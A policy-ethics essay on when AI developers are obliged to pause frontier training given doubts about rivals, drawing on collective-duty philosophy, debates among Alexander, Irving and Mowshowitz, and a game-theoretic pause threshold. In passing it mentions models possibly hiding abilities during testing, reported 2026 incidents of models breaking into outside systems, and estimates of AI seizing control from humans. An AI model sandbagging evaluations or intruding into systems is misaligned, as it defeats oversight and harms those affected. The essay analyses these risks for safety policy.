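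Aas reaches a similar conclusion about removing obstacles. Someone who orders a meal knowing that the restaurant takes only cash must be willing to pay in cash, not just willing to pay somehow. More generally, if there is only one way to do something, a duty to be willing to do it includes a duty to be willing to do it that way.

Aas applies this to the German officers who might have overthrown Hitler. Lawford-Smith had argued that the army was unable to do it, because informers were everywhere and confiding in the wrong person meant death. Aas replies that this depends on what the officers could have done about the mistrust. If their code of honour forbade the lies needed to get round the secret police, but they could have given it up, then they could have become willing to act, removed the barriers to showing it, signalled to one another, and acted. If all this was possible and not too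 dangerous to ask of them, the army failed to fulfil a duty, but it had no such duty if the barriers could not be overcome.

American competition law is one barrier to a joint pause. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that if a court regarded such a pause as a restriction of output, it would be illegal per se, meaning that the court would not weigh its benefits. But the risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. A developer that cites competition law as a barrier should therefore also look for a form of pause that carries less risk, or ask the government for permission.

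Another barrier is that nobody knows how a rival would answer until someone asks. A blog post, *If bad guys don't pause, do you?*, proposes that a company circulate an agreement that binds nobody until a critical mass of developers has signed. The company should let its competitors reject the agreement instead of assuming that they will, keep a record, and publicise any refusal. Meanwhile it could keep training at the frontier or slightly behind. This comes close to what Aas requires, and the company gives up little by doing it. It also produces the evidence that Lawford-Smith's rule requires, since a written refusal is a far better ground for believing that a rival will not pause than a guess about its motives.

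However, readiness to do one's part means little until someone has said what the part is. Schulz (2023) argues in *So What's My Part?* that a group's duty does not determine what each member must do. If ten guests together have a claim to a whole birthday cake, we can conclude that each should get a tenth only if we also assume that they should share it equally. Likewise, a student society that ought to organise a protest still has to decide who will get the permit and who will paint the banner.

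Developers face a harder version of this problem, because different ways of arranging a pause favour different companies. If all of them stop for the same three months, the leader keeps its lead, whereas stopping at the same level of capability lets followers train until they catch up. A leader could sincerely be ready for the first arrangement and a follower for the second, and each could accuse the other of refusing to pause.

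*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) offers one way to define each developer's part in a pause. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work on it. The other developers are warned and pause related work, and all of them resume only after taking adequate precautions. By agreeing to a scheme like this, a company tells others what its readiness consists of, which it does not do by saying only that it would "do its share".

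### Three labs in deadlock

Developers can all be ready to pause and still not do so. Imagine three labs that would all prefer a joint pause. Every Monday, each lab checks what the other two did the previous week. If both paused, it pauses for the coming week; otherwise it trains. Once all three have paused, the pause continues, because each lab sees two paused rivals every Monday. But if all three start out training, they keep training, because none of them ever sees its rivals pause. They are then deadlocked, as two developers can be in an assurance game.

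One lab cannot break the deadlock by pausing first. If A stops and stays stopped, B and C still see each other training, so both continue. A and B can break it together, but only if they stay paused until C joins them. Suppose they pause for one week. The following Monday, C sees two paused rivals and stops, but A and B each see that C was training and start again. A week later, C sees that they have restarted and does the same. If A and B had committed to two weeks, C would have joined them in the second week and the pause would have held.

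The result also depends on how many other labs each lab needs to see pause before it will do the same. If B needed only one, A could start the process alone. B would join in the second week and C in the third, provided that A stayed paused for all three weeks. So a developer that wants to know whether a provisional pause would work has to know its rivals' specific conditions for joining.

Telling each other about these simple conditions may not resolve members' doubts. If A learns that B will pause once A and C have, A still does not know whether B will pause, because that depends partly on what A does. Goodin saw this problem and offered a solution, which Aas adopts in a footnote. The solution is that members may need a more complex willingness, which for two parties is "I will if you will, and I will if you will if I will."

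The opening clause is the ordinary condition, which depends on what the other party does. The added clause depends on what the other party is ready to do. With two labs, A pauses if B pauses, and also if B would pause in response to A. Once A knows that B holds the ordinary condition, A pauses under the added clause. B then sees that A has paused and pauses too, under its ordinary condition.

With three labs, more than one needs the added clause. If only A has it, A stops because B and C are ready, but B and C each wait for the other to stop. If A and B both have it, both stop, and C joins them as long as they stay stopped until it reacts. If all three have it and all three know this, they can stop on the same day, and nobody has to go first. The labs need to know about each other's clauses because a lab that keeps its clause secret gives its rivals nothing to respond to, and the deadlock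 continues.

The inner "if" has to describe how a rival would actually respond. In elementary logic, "if A pauses, then B pauses" counts as true whenever A does not pause, whatever B does. If A read its added clause this way, as (A → B) → A, then A → B would be true by default while A was training, and the clause would require A to pause. The formula logically implies that A pauses, so the lab would have promised to pause unconditionally. To avoid that, A needs evidence that its own pause would lead B to stop.

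Fanciullo, in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, uses a similar structure for a different purpose. In his main case, adapted from Derek Parfit, 10,000 people each have a pint of water they could add to a cart for 10,000 wounded people in a desert. No single pint makes a noticeable difference. Fanciullo argues that each person should form an intention to add the water if and only if enough particular others form the same intention. Once they believe the others have done so, their conditional intentions become outright ones. Each contribution then makes a difference, because if any one person had dropped out, the rest would have too.

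He insists on particular others because an intention that depended on "enough people, whoever they are" would survive the loss of any one of them. Similarly, a company that publicly names the rivals whose pause it is waiting for gives each of them a reason to think its own decision matters. But naming every competitor also gives each a veto, including any that wants the race to continue. Three frontier labs can make their contributions count without requiring every competitor to pause, so they would do better to name a sufficient group and allow substitutes.

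### When rivals share a duty

Aas uses readiness to explain when a group has a duty. He conjectures that a group ought to do something if and only if two conditions hold. First, its members have a duty to be prepared to do their parts once they are sure enough that enough others will do theirs. Second, if all the members fulfilled that duty, the group would be sufficiently likely to act. The group doesn't have to be organised already, but it needs some way of turning its members' readiness into action.

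Suppose the beachgoers in Collins's example are all too lazy to help the swimmer. Collins would blame each of them for not trying to organise the others. Aas asks how any of them could have had that duty when everyone else was too lazy to respond. He prefers to say that the beachgoers as a group failed to save the swimmer, and that each of them failed by not being ready. When people have searched frantically for a way to reach a swimmer, he thinks it natural to say that "they tried" to save him, even though none of them could have tried to do it alone. This example is suggestive, but it depends a good deal on how people happen to talk.

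He gives three questions for testing whether a group has a duty, and the beach example shows how the answer to each could be no. The beachgoers may be unable to swim, the water may be full of sharks, or the group may have no common language for organising a rescue. For developers, the questions are whether enough of them can form the necessary intentions, whether they have sufficient reason to, and whether a pause would probably follow if they did.

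**Member ability.** A company's intention is largely a decision that its procedures have produced. An observer can ask who has the authority to stop training, whether the board has approved the conditions for using that authority, and whether a stop order has ever worked, as OpenAI's did in September. Aas suggests that internal politics may have left some of the great powers unable to do their part against Germany in the 1930s, in which case their inaction would have been terrible but not wrong. Investor pressure does not make a company unable in this way as long as its board could still back a pause.

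**Member reasons.** Whether a developer has sufficient reason to be ready depends on what would be lost if it paused along with the others. Aas notes that one's reasons for a conditional intention depend on the reasons one would have if the condition were met. A developer therefore cannot object to being ready on the ground that its rivals would overtake it, because it only has to be ready to pause if they pause too. It can still object that it would lose revenue, or that patients and others would have to wait for benefits.

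Observers can learn a lot by asking a company whether it would stop training if all its serious rivals verifiably stopped tomorrow. If it says yes, it should be able to show its plan for stopping, but a company that would keep training has some other reason for racing and should defend that reason.

Even if every developer were ready to pause, they might not be able to do it together. A joint pause depends on an agreed definition of what has to stop, a lawful way to talk, some means of checking that rivals have stopped, and enough participating companies that an outsider could not take over the lead. No single developer can supply all of these, but outsiders can see whether it has answered proposals, suggested terms and offered its own training for inspection. A company that declined to discuss definitions and then argued that the industry had no common definition would be relying on an obstacle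 it had helped create.

Philosophers disagree about whether unwillingness counts as inability. In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson describe two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, who can rescue two children from a burning building only if both head for the same room. Frank Hindriks would say that if Agnetha is unwilling, Benny is unable to contribute, so they are unable to save the children together. Collins reaches a similar result by comparing Benny to someone too afraid of heights to try to climb the Eiffel Tower. If they are right, one developer could cancel the whole group's duty, and its own duty as a member, by flatly refusing to pause.

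Blomberg and Petersson answer that a pianist and a flautist who refuse to play together are still able to play a duet. If one refuses, the other loses the opportunity to use that ability but still has it. This is the better view of developers. A company can control its unwillingness, whereas a person can't control a phobia, and it would be strange if a company could abolish a duty by refusing to take part in it.

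The same authors also differ from Aas in denying that a group's duty must give each member a duty to contribute. If Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is too weak-willed to go in, neither has a duty to make a useless attempt, although together they still ought to save the children. The authors think each neighbour has, at most, a duty to go in if the other does. The example is a good argument against requiring pointless action, but Aas does not require that. He would say that two weak-willed neighbours have both failed to be ready, which explains more clearly why each seems to be at fault.

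### Reasons that remain when others refuse

On Aas's account, a developer that is ready and has done what it can to remove the obstacles may keep training while its rivals do. Christopher Woodard thinks it could still have a reason to stop. In *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, Woodard (2003) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a newly qualified chemist with a young family whose only job offer is to develop chemical weapons. If he refuses, someone equally capable will take the job and do it just as vigorously. Woodard thinks George would be right to refuse. The best thing the chemists could do together is stop this research entirely, and refusing is George's part in that, even though they never will.

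Many philosophers who accept reasons of this kind think such reasons exist only when enough others are willing to cooperate. Woodard rejects this restriction by comparing groups with individuals. Someone deciding whether to go on a diet asks what she could do, so she still counts dieting as an option even if she predicts that she won't feel like it. Woodard thinks members of a group should likewise ask what everyone could do, not what everyone is willing to do.

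Woodard recognises an objection to the comparison. The dieter's prediction depends partly on what she now decides, whereas a rival's conduct may not depend on one's own decision at all. He replies that in both cases the prediction is irrelevant to what the options are, though it may affect how strong the reasons for them are.

A more practical worry is that this would make people reckless. Everyone in a country could switch to driving on the other side of the road, but nobody should switch alone. Woodard (2017) answers in *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons* that an action's own consequences also provide reasons, which can outweigh the reason to play one's part in a good pattern. Nobody should drive on the wrong side because doing so kills people. He thinks this explanation is enough, without adding that the reason to play one's part has disappeared.

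Woodard tests this with a case in which acting alone does neither good nor harm. Paddy and Compo can each cut their carbon emissions by 100 grams, and the environment benefits only if together they cut 200. Whatever Paddy cuts, Compo adds to his own emissions. Woodard believes Paddy still has a reason to cut, though he admits not everyone will share this intuition. Markets often work similarly, because if one person does not buy the petrol, someone else will.

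A frontier developer resembles Paddy if its rivals would do the work it stopped doing. But its pause would still have consequences, and these could easily matter more than the reason Woodard describes. His argument is stronger for an engineer deciding whether to take a job at a frontier lab. She is in almost the same position as George, since her refusal would hardly change the race.

Woodard's view is compatible with Aas's, because a reason to stop is weaker than a duty to stop. A developer could fulfil its member duty by being ready and still have some reason to pause alone. In his earlier paper, Woodard leaves open the possibility that this reason does not exist when the others are reasonably unwilling to play their parts. If a rival declined to pause because it had good evidence that a pause would make everyone less safe, its refusal might remove the reason. The reason would remain if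 the rival declined only because it wanted to win.

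## Whether a rival's likely conduct justifies continuing

Philosophers mostly test this excuse with rescue cases, in which the people who might help had nothing to do with the danger. A frontier developer whose training run goes wrong, however, will have caused the disaster. If it paused, it would be stopping its own dangerous activity rather than coming to anyone's aid. Rules made for rescuers may therefore be too lenient for developers.

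### Helping and endangering

A duty to help requires people to make some sacrifice to reduce a danger, whoever caused it. A duty not to endanger requires them not to create or increase a danger to others without a good enough reason. Most people treat the second duty as stricter. Someone who won't spend £2,000 to save a stranger's life may be selfish, but someone who saves £2,000 by skipping brake repairs on a school bus is much worse.

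A duty to act can also depend on other people's cooperation in a way that a duty to refrain does not. A hiker who can't lift a fallen tree alone has an excuse for not trying if her companion refuses to help, because her effort would be wasted. But suppose ten motorists are racing down a street where children play. An eleventh can still keep to the speed limit, and the children then have ten dangerous cars to avoid instead of eleven. The same applies to AI developers as long as each adds a risk of its own.

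Restraint looks less useful when somebody else would step in, as with George, the chemist whose refusal would not stop the weapons research. But a hired killer can't defend himself by proving that his client was ready to hire someone else. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences has to reject this excuse because of its effects, perhaps by pointing out that there would be more killers if society accepted it.

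Other people's conduct can justify endangering someone if doing so reduces the total danger. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of land ahead of a wildfire to deprive it of fuel. Their fire may threaten a farmhouse, but they act rightly and need no excuse if the wildfire would have destroyed more, nothing safer would have worked, and they took proper care.

If these judgments are right, a developer has to justify continuing by showing that it makes the public safer, not just that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

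### How much risk anyone may impose

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a family in a taxi at a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, the possible benefits and harms were both vastly larger, and the people at risk had not been asked. Häggström thinks each difference gave Altman a stronger obligation than the driver to hold back.

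The missing estimate has that effect only if developers bear the burden of proof, since the unknown probability could also be tiny. Häggström thinks developers do bear it and must show that the risk is small before deployment. He thinks they have failed to do so, because no finite set of tests covers everything a model will encounter in use and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. He also puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, but that is a personal judgment, and the burden of proof doesn't depend on it.

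Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest probability of human extinction from AI that a person would accept in order to continue developing it. Aaronson's own figure is 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, and several companies now release several models a year.

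Consent is harder to apply. If every person could veto a project that might affect them, almost no large project could go ahead, and if they can't, it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström would settle for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. No such election has taken place. This weakens the comparison with firefighters, because they usually work for a public authority, while a company that endangers people to protect them from a worse company has appointed itself.

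### "Someone less careful will do it"

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes a June blog post in which Anthropic worried that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". A critical post, *alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, presents a blunter version of this worry as the best case for using AI to work out how to align more powerful AI. The argument is that the plan may well kill everyone, but it is still the best option available because some other company would use even worse techniques.

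The full argument needs more premises than its short versions suggest. Here "we" is the developer making it.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| If we stop, another developer will soon build dangerously capable AI anyway. | Stopping prevents the danger or delays it, so we should stop. |
| That developer is more likely than we are to cause a disaster. | The public gains nothing from having us do it instead. |
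| If we continue, we have a good chance of getting there first, with enough time to make use of our greater care. | The careless developer probably wins anyway, and we have added our own risk. |
| Once there, we can prevent the careless developer from causing a disaster later. | The public faces our risk and then theirs. |
| Our racing does not make others so much faster or more careless that it cancels the benefit. | We have helped to create the emergency we cite. |
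| It is permissible to endanger people if that reduces the total danger to them. | Continuing is wrong even if everything above is true. |

The argument concludes that "we may continue". Every premise except the last is empirical, so a developer that relies on the argument owes the public evidence about itself and its rivals.

The premise that the leading developer could prevent a later disaster gets little attention, although the case for continuing depends heavily on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival has a 20 per cent chance. If the careful developer builds its AI first and can then protect everyone from the rival's, continuing cuts the risk of disaster from 20 per cent to 10. If it can't, the public faces both risks in turn, and the total rises to 28 per cent. The leader might protect people by building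 defences, or by using its AI to force the rival to stop, which would take a degree of power that nobody has agreed to give a private company.

Racing can also erase most of the benefit of continuing. Suppose the careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of being first, and whoever is first can protect everyone from the other. If the careful developer's own risk is 10 per cent and its rival's is 20 per cent, the danger is 14 per cent if the careful developer continues and 20 per cent if it stops. But the closer race may make both companies cut corners. If that raises their risks to 16 and 25 per cent, the danger from continuing is 19.6 per cent, only 0.4 percentage points lower than if the careful developer stops.

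It also matters who would replace the developer that stops. If Anthropic alone stopped now, OpenAI and Google would take the lead, not a Chinese company. Models from all three companies broke into outside systems during 2026, which gives little reason to think any of the companies is much safer than the others. A developer has a better reason to cite China when the question is whether all three should stop.

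If American developers slow down, their lead may last longer than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American ones. They learn from American models' outputs, published research and methods that others have already shown to work. If they moved at half their present speed with nobody to follow, a six-month lead would last a year. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American developers' computing power or methods would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. An indefinite stop, however, would eventually let Chinese developers pass them.

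Evidence about how much safer a careful leader would be is weaker still. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk that AI systems seize control from humans at 7 per cent under strong international cooperation, with ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's estimates, and they compare levels of political will rather than companies. If they are roughly right, care matters a great deal, but the safest plan depends on having ten years, and no company can gain that much time from a lead of a few months.

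Amodei's public defence of Anthropic relies less on being first. As Mowshowitz quotes him, the company's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving other companies reasons to copy them, rather than building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but points out that it would also work for a company in second place. At most, then, it justifies staying close to the frontier, not pushing it forward.

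### The dispute over stopping alone

On 31 October the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defended a version of the argument in which the careful developers do eventually pause. He distinguishes Plan A, a global pause that preferably lasts decades, from Plan C, which is for a world where the race goes on regardless. In Plan C, the companies that take alignment most seriously pause together for as long as their lead over the next company lasts, spend that time on safety research, and release their AI just before the others overtake them. He calls this "burning the lead" and wants the companies to do it late, so that they can conduct the research with AI on the brink of superintelligence.

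SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what they expect their rivals to do, that their employees should resign, and that countries should act alone to restrict AI if necessary. He complains that people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race continues. A careful company that stopped now would have no lead left to use for safety research when that research was most valuable.

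Alexander still prefers Plan A. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue published in March on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, someone proposes a mutual pause and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one.

Three days after his October post, he faced a similar complaint. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) accused him of attacking the weakest kind of unilateral pause, and added that he admits this deep in the post. Irving was formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He defends a provisional pause, in which the company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them.

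This answers much of the worry about a wasted lead. If a company is six months ahead and pauses for six weeks while its rivals continue, it still has a lead of about four and a half months. The rest of Alexander's objection is about when a company should pause alone and for how long.

Irving argues that getting a company to promise a pause on condition that others pause too is not always easier than getting it to pause alone, even though the conditional promise requires nothing until the others pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, interpreted with game theory, and companies seldom do that. If a rival announces that it has stopped training but its data centres use as much electricity as before, it might be serving customers or it might be cheating. Anyone at the company that made the promise who would rather keep training can insist that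 the rival is cheating. A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, without first agreeing a definition with everyone else.

A provisional pause only partly avoids this problem, because the company stops first but must eventually judge whether its rivals have followed.

Plan C is more exposed to the same difficulty because its companies would have to recognise the last safe moment, estimate how far behind their rivals were, and stop just when their models had become most valuable. The danger might be more obvious by then, which would help. Still, if a company is unwilling to stop for six weeks now, outsiders have little reason to expect it to give up its whole lead later. Reed quotes Irving as saying that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed to, but that the heads of the companies "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

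Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, applies similar reasoning to the United States as a whole. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei's view that a pause is undesirable. It would pause research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if that failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The group therefore accepts "someone else will do it" as a reason to resume only after an attempt at agreement has failed.

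Mowshowitz, replying to Alexander on 2 November, rejects the argument outright when people use it to show that building dangerous AI is fine. He calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule whatever good may come of it. But he does not think morality consists only of such rules, and says costs and benefits might at some point justify building it anyway, provided nobody pretends that it has stopped being wrong. This leaves some room for the firefighters' kind of justification, but he requires a very good reason from anyone who claims it. He also agrees with Alexander that people should prepare in case a global pause fails, and calls this the strongest point in the post.

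Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange on how well that fallback would work. Alexander thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, finds it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explains that he started from his overall estimate of a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and took a little less than half of that as the chance of failure, because a really good Plan C would be much better than what he expects to happen. His figure therefore doesn't rest on any account of what researchers could do in six to twelve months, which the case for saving the lead depends on.

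Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a different objection in late November. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that Plan C amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for national dominance, because in both cases people who believe they are the good ones conclude that they should accelerate. He asks what would happen if everyone reasoned like that. He also objects by citing Alexander's own earlier advice to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence.

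Any developer can justify continuing by believing it is more careful than its rivals. Each of the three leading developers could sincerely believe this, and each has a large financial stake in the answer. Vitalik's test is a weaker objection to a stricter rule, under which a developer may continue only if independent evaluators find it clearly safer than whoever would replace it. All developers could follow this rule without all of them racing, because the least careful one could never qualify.

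*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply, which compares careful developers with people stuck in other bad contests. Alexander would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In one of Pace's own comparisons, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

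Each set of comparisons assumes part of what is in dispute. Ukraine's defence does not risk killing everyone in countries that stayed out of the war. The nuclear comparison is closer, but a country that keeps its existing weapons resembles a developer that keeps its present models, and nobody in this dispute is asking developers to delete those. Pace's doomsday device has no use except destruction and is about equally deadly whoever builds it, but Alexander would deny that either is true of AI. The disagreement depends on how much safer a careful developer would be, and neither side has much evidence about that.

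### Closing one company for good

Some critics want more than a provisional pause. They think one frontier developer, no matter which, should shut down and announce that it can't make the technology safe and refuses to be the company that kills everyone. They argue that governments would have trouble ignoring a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that shut down for that reason, and that other developers would see that at least one company was serious about the danger.

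Shutting down is a more credible signal than signing an appeal because it is almost impossible to fake. But audiences may still misread it. If a developer that was losing money or falling behind shut down, many people would take its warning for an excuse, so a convincing signal would probably have to come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Closing also has drawbacks that a provisional pause avoids. A company that no longer exists can't answer a rival's offer, take part in a mutual pause or start again if nobody follows. Its researchers might go to competitors. If it was the developer most willing to pause, those left at the frontier would be less willing on average. The public would also lose the company's safety research. Instead of closing, the company could continue that research for some years by ending capability work and spending all its money on safety and on persuading others. It could study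 existing models or ones that other companies gave it access to.

A permanent closure is therefore hard to defend as a signal when a company could send much the same message with a long and costly pause. The duty not to endanger others is a better reason to close. If a company concludes that nobody can build this technology safely, it has no more right to continue than the taxi driver has to jump the bridge, whether or not anyone notices when it stops. Individual employees can resign for the same reason with fewer of the drawbacks, since their employer carries on without them. Mowshowitz thinks resignations obviously help raise the alarm, whereas Alexander thinks they sacrifice the fallback plan for little or no gain.

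### When restraint backfires

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, sets out the wider case for restraint and its dangers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He starts from the claim that making each new level of capability safe takes time. Opponents of restraint may deny that humanity could ever need more time than a race allows. If they admit that it could, he thinks their plan for those situations amounts to dying. He is most confident about "building the brakes", meaning making restraint possible in case stronger evidence shows that it is needed.

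A pause would be hard to enforce fully. Governments can trace the specialised chips that large training runs need, because the supply chain is narrow, but they can't easily monitor research on better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the rules becomes more dangerous, so a pause limited to large training runs becomes less effective over time. This is a reason to prefer the stronger of Irving's two versions, which also stops small-scale capability research.

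Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which lets development resume once it is safe enough. Countries that wanted to approve each other's next steps might have to share algorithms and other secrets. He fears that such an international system could concentrate power and centralise AI development. Restraint could also give authoritarian governments an advantage, provoke a political backlash, or let unused technical advances pile up and then reach an unprepared society all at once. He still thinks people should try hard to make restraint work.

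Most of these dangers come from international agreements. A single company that stops for two months centralises nothing and needs no foreign government's approval to resume. It could still lose ground to an authoritarian state or cause a backlash, but a short pause limits both risks. A developer can therefore share all of Carlsmith's worries about a global pause without objecting to a brief pause of its own.

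### Taking up the slack

If some developers stop and others don't, those that stop may have to do more than if everyone had stopped. Philosophers have debated this problem mainly in connection with poverty. Peter Singer holds that people must give more when others give less, because the suffering they could prevent is just as bad either way. Liam Murphy, David Miller and L. J. Cohen object that this is unfair to conscientious people, who end up doing other people's shares as well as their own.

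Aaron Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that the result is unfair but blames the shirkers instead of the principle. In one case, two children are drowning, and each of two bystanders could easily save one. One bystander does nothing, and the other only just manages to save both. Finley says the idle bystander did wrong twice, by failing in his duty to a child, even though she survived, and by pushing his share of the work onto the other rescuer.

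Cohen worried that such a duty would tempt people to leave the work to others. Finley answers that "expect" has two meanings. We may expect someone to do her share, in the sense that she ought to, while also expecting her to do nothing, in the sense that we predict it from what we know of her. If we predict that she will do nothing, others have more to do, but she still owes the same share.

Finley also considers two shirkers who each cite the other's inaction as an excuse. Six children are drowning, and three rescuers could each save two easily and three at most. One rescuer saves three, Smith and Jones save nobody, and three children die. Jones says he added nothing to the rescuer's burden, since with Smith idle she would have had to save three anyway. Smith can say the same of Jones. Finley replies with an idea that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed to explain why people should vote.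 Each voter pushes towards one result and so helps to bring it about, even if no single vote decides it. Smith and Jones likewise each pushed towards an unfair burden on the rescuer. The same reply applies to two developers that each say the other would have raced anyway.

The comparison with rescue is limited because no one can refrain on another's behalf. A rescuer can save a second child if another rescuer won't, but a developer that has stopped its own training can't also stop its rival's. It can compensate for a rival's failure to pause only in other ways, such as by pausing for longer, funding ways to check who has stopped, or doing safety research that its rivals neglect.

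Taking up others' slack means something different if there is a limit to the total risk that developers may impose. Suppose four developers may together impose a 2 per cent risk of disaster, or roughly half a per cent each, and two of them use up the whole allowance by imposing 1 per cent each. On a view like Singer's, the other two should now impose no risk, while on a view like Murphy's they may still impose their fair share of half a per cent. Neither view allows them to impose 1 per cent because the others did. A developer that wants to impose more than its share needs a separate argument that everyone is safer if it continues.

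A developer that races because its rivals are careless has to use its lead to make AI safer, since that is what supposedly justified the race. Similarly, someone who speeds to get an injured man to hospital loses her justification for speeding if she stops to shop. The developer would have to put a large part of its computing power into safety research, share the results with the rivals it considers careless, and say in advance when it will pause and use up its lead. If it uses the lead to develop new products instead, its rivals' carelessness no longer justifies the risk it imposes.

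A developer that kept training while its rivals paused may also owe them something. Finley suggests that shirkers might have to compensate the people who did their share of the work. If the developer won its rivals' customers by continuing, it could at least pay for the inspections and safety research that the pause required.

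## Models of how much doubt makes pausing a bad choice

Aas argues that a developer has to pause only if it is sure enough that its rivals will too, and that how sure it must be depends on what would happen to it if it paused alone. He gives no figure, but one can be calculated using game theory if each possible outcome is assigned a value. The figure is the lowest probability of a rival pausing at which pausing is the better choice for the developer.

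### Deriving the threshold

Two developers choose at the same moment whether to pause or race. Four values describe the results for one of them:

- a: both pause.
- b: it pauses alone.
- c: it races while its rival pauses.
- d: both race.

Let p be the chance, in the developer's judgment, that its rival will pause. Pausing is then worth pa + (1 − p)b on average, and racing is worth pc + (1 − p)d. Pausing is at least as good when

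p(a − c) ≥ (1 − p)(d − b)

Here a − c is what the developer gains by pausing if its rival pauses too, and d − b is what it loses by pausing if its rival races. In an assurance game both differences are positive, and solving for p gives

p ≥ (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Suppose a is 4, b is 0, c is 3 and d is 1. The possible gain and the possible loss are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2. A developer does better to pause if it puts its rival's chance of pausing at 60 per cent, and better to race if it puts that chance at 40 per cent. The numbers in the earlier tables only ranked the outcomes, but calculating a threshold requires amounts, as used here. If pausing alone were ruinous and b were −8, the ranking would stay the same but the threshold would rise to 9/10.

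A provisional pause, by contrast, lowers the threshold by limiting the possible loss. If it raises b from 0 to 0.8, the possible loss shrinks to 0.2 and the threshold falls to 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. A developer that is 80 per cent sure its rival will race would still do better to pause. But a short pause may achieve less when rivals join it. If a fell from 4 to 3.2, the possible gain would also shrink to 0.2 and the threshold would return to 1/2. A provisional pause therefore works best when the developer will extend it if others follow.

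The formula applies only when both differences are positive. There are three other cases:

| | a is above c | c is above a |
|---|---|---|
| d is above b | Pause if p is high enough | Race, whatever p is |
| b is above d | Pause, whatever p is | Pause if p is low enough |

If a is greater than c and b is greater than d, pausing is better even when the rival is certain to race, so no amount of doubt about the rival can justify racing. The top right corner is the prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom right corner, each developer wants one of them to pause but would prefer that the other do it. Askell and colleagues note that in games of this kind, an agent is less inclined to cooperate the more it trusts the other to do so.

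Doubt also grows with the number of rivals. Suppose four rivals must all pause, and each will do so with a chance of 0.8, independently of the rest. The chance that all four pause is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A developer with a threshold of 1/2 should then race, even though it thinks each rival will probably pause. To pause, it would need to be about 84 per cent sure of each one. If any three of the four are enough, the chance rises to 0.82. It also rises if the rivals' decisions are linked. If all four will do whatever the US government asks, the chance that they all pause could be as high as 0.8.

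Askell and colleagues used the same comparison in 2019 for companies deciding how much to spend on safety, and their five factors correspond to the five variables in the formula. They add that p can change quickly, because a company that visibly trusts a rival more gives it a reason to trust in return, and distrust spreads the same way. They also think that modeling the decision as a game played only once makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. However, they accept that very rapid AI progress would leave less time for this.

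### Four worlds

The formula is only as reliable as the values put into it, and most of the research tries to derive those values from facts about the race. An early attempt, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), models several teams that each skimp on safety to finish first. In this model, the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information.

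Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply the idea to two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Four variables settle what each state should do:

- The capability gap is how far one state leads the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
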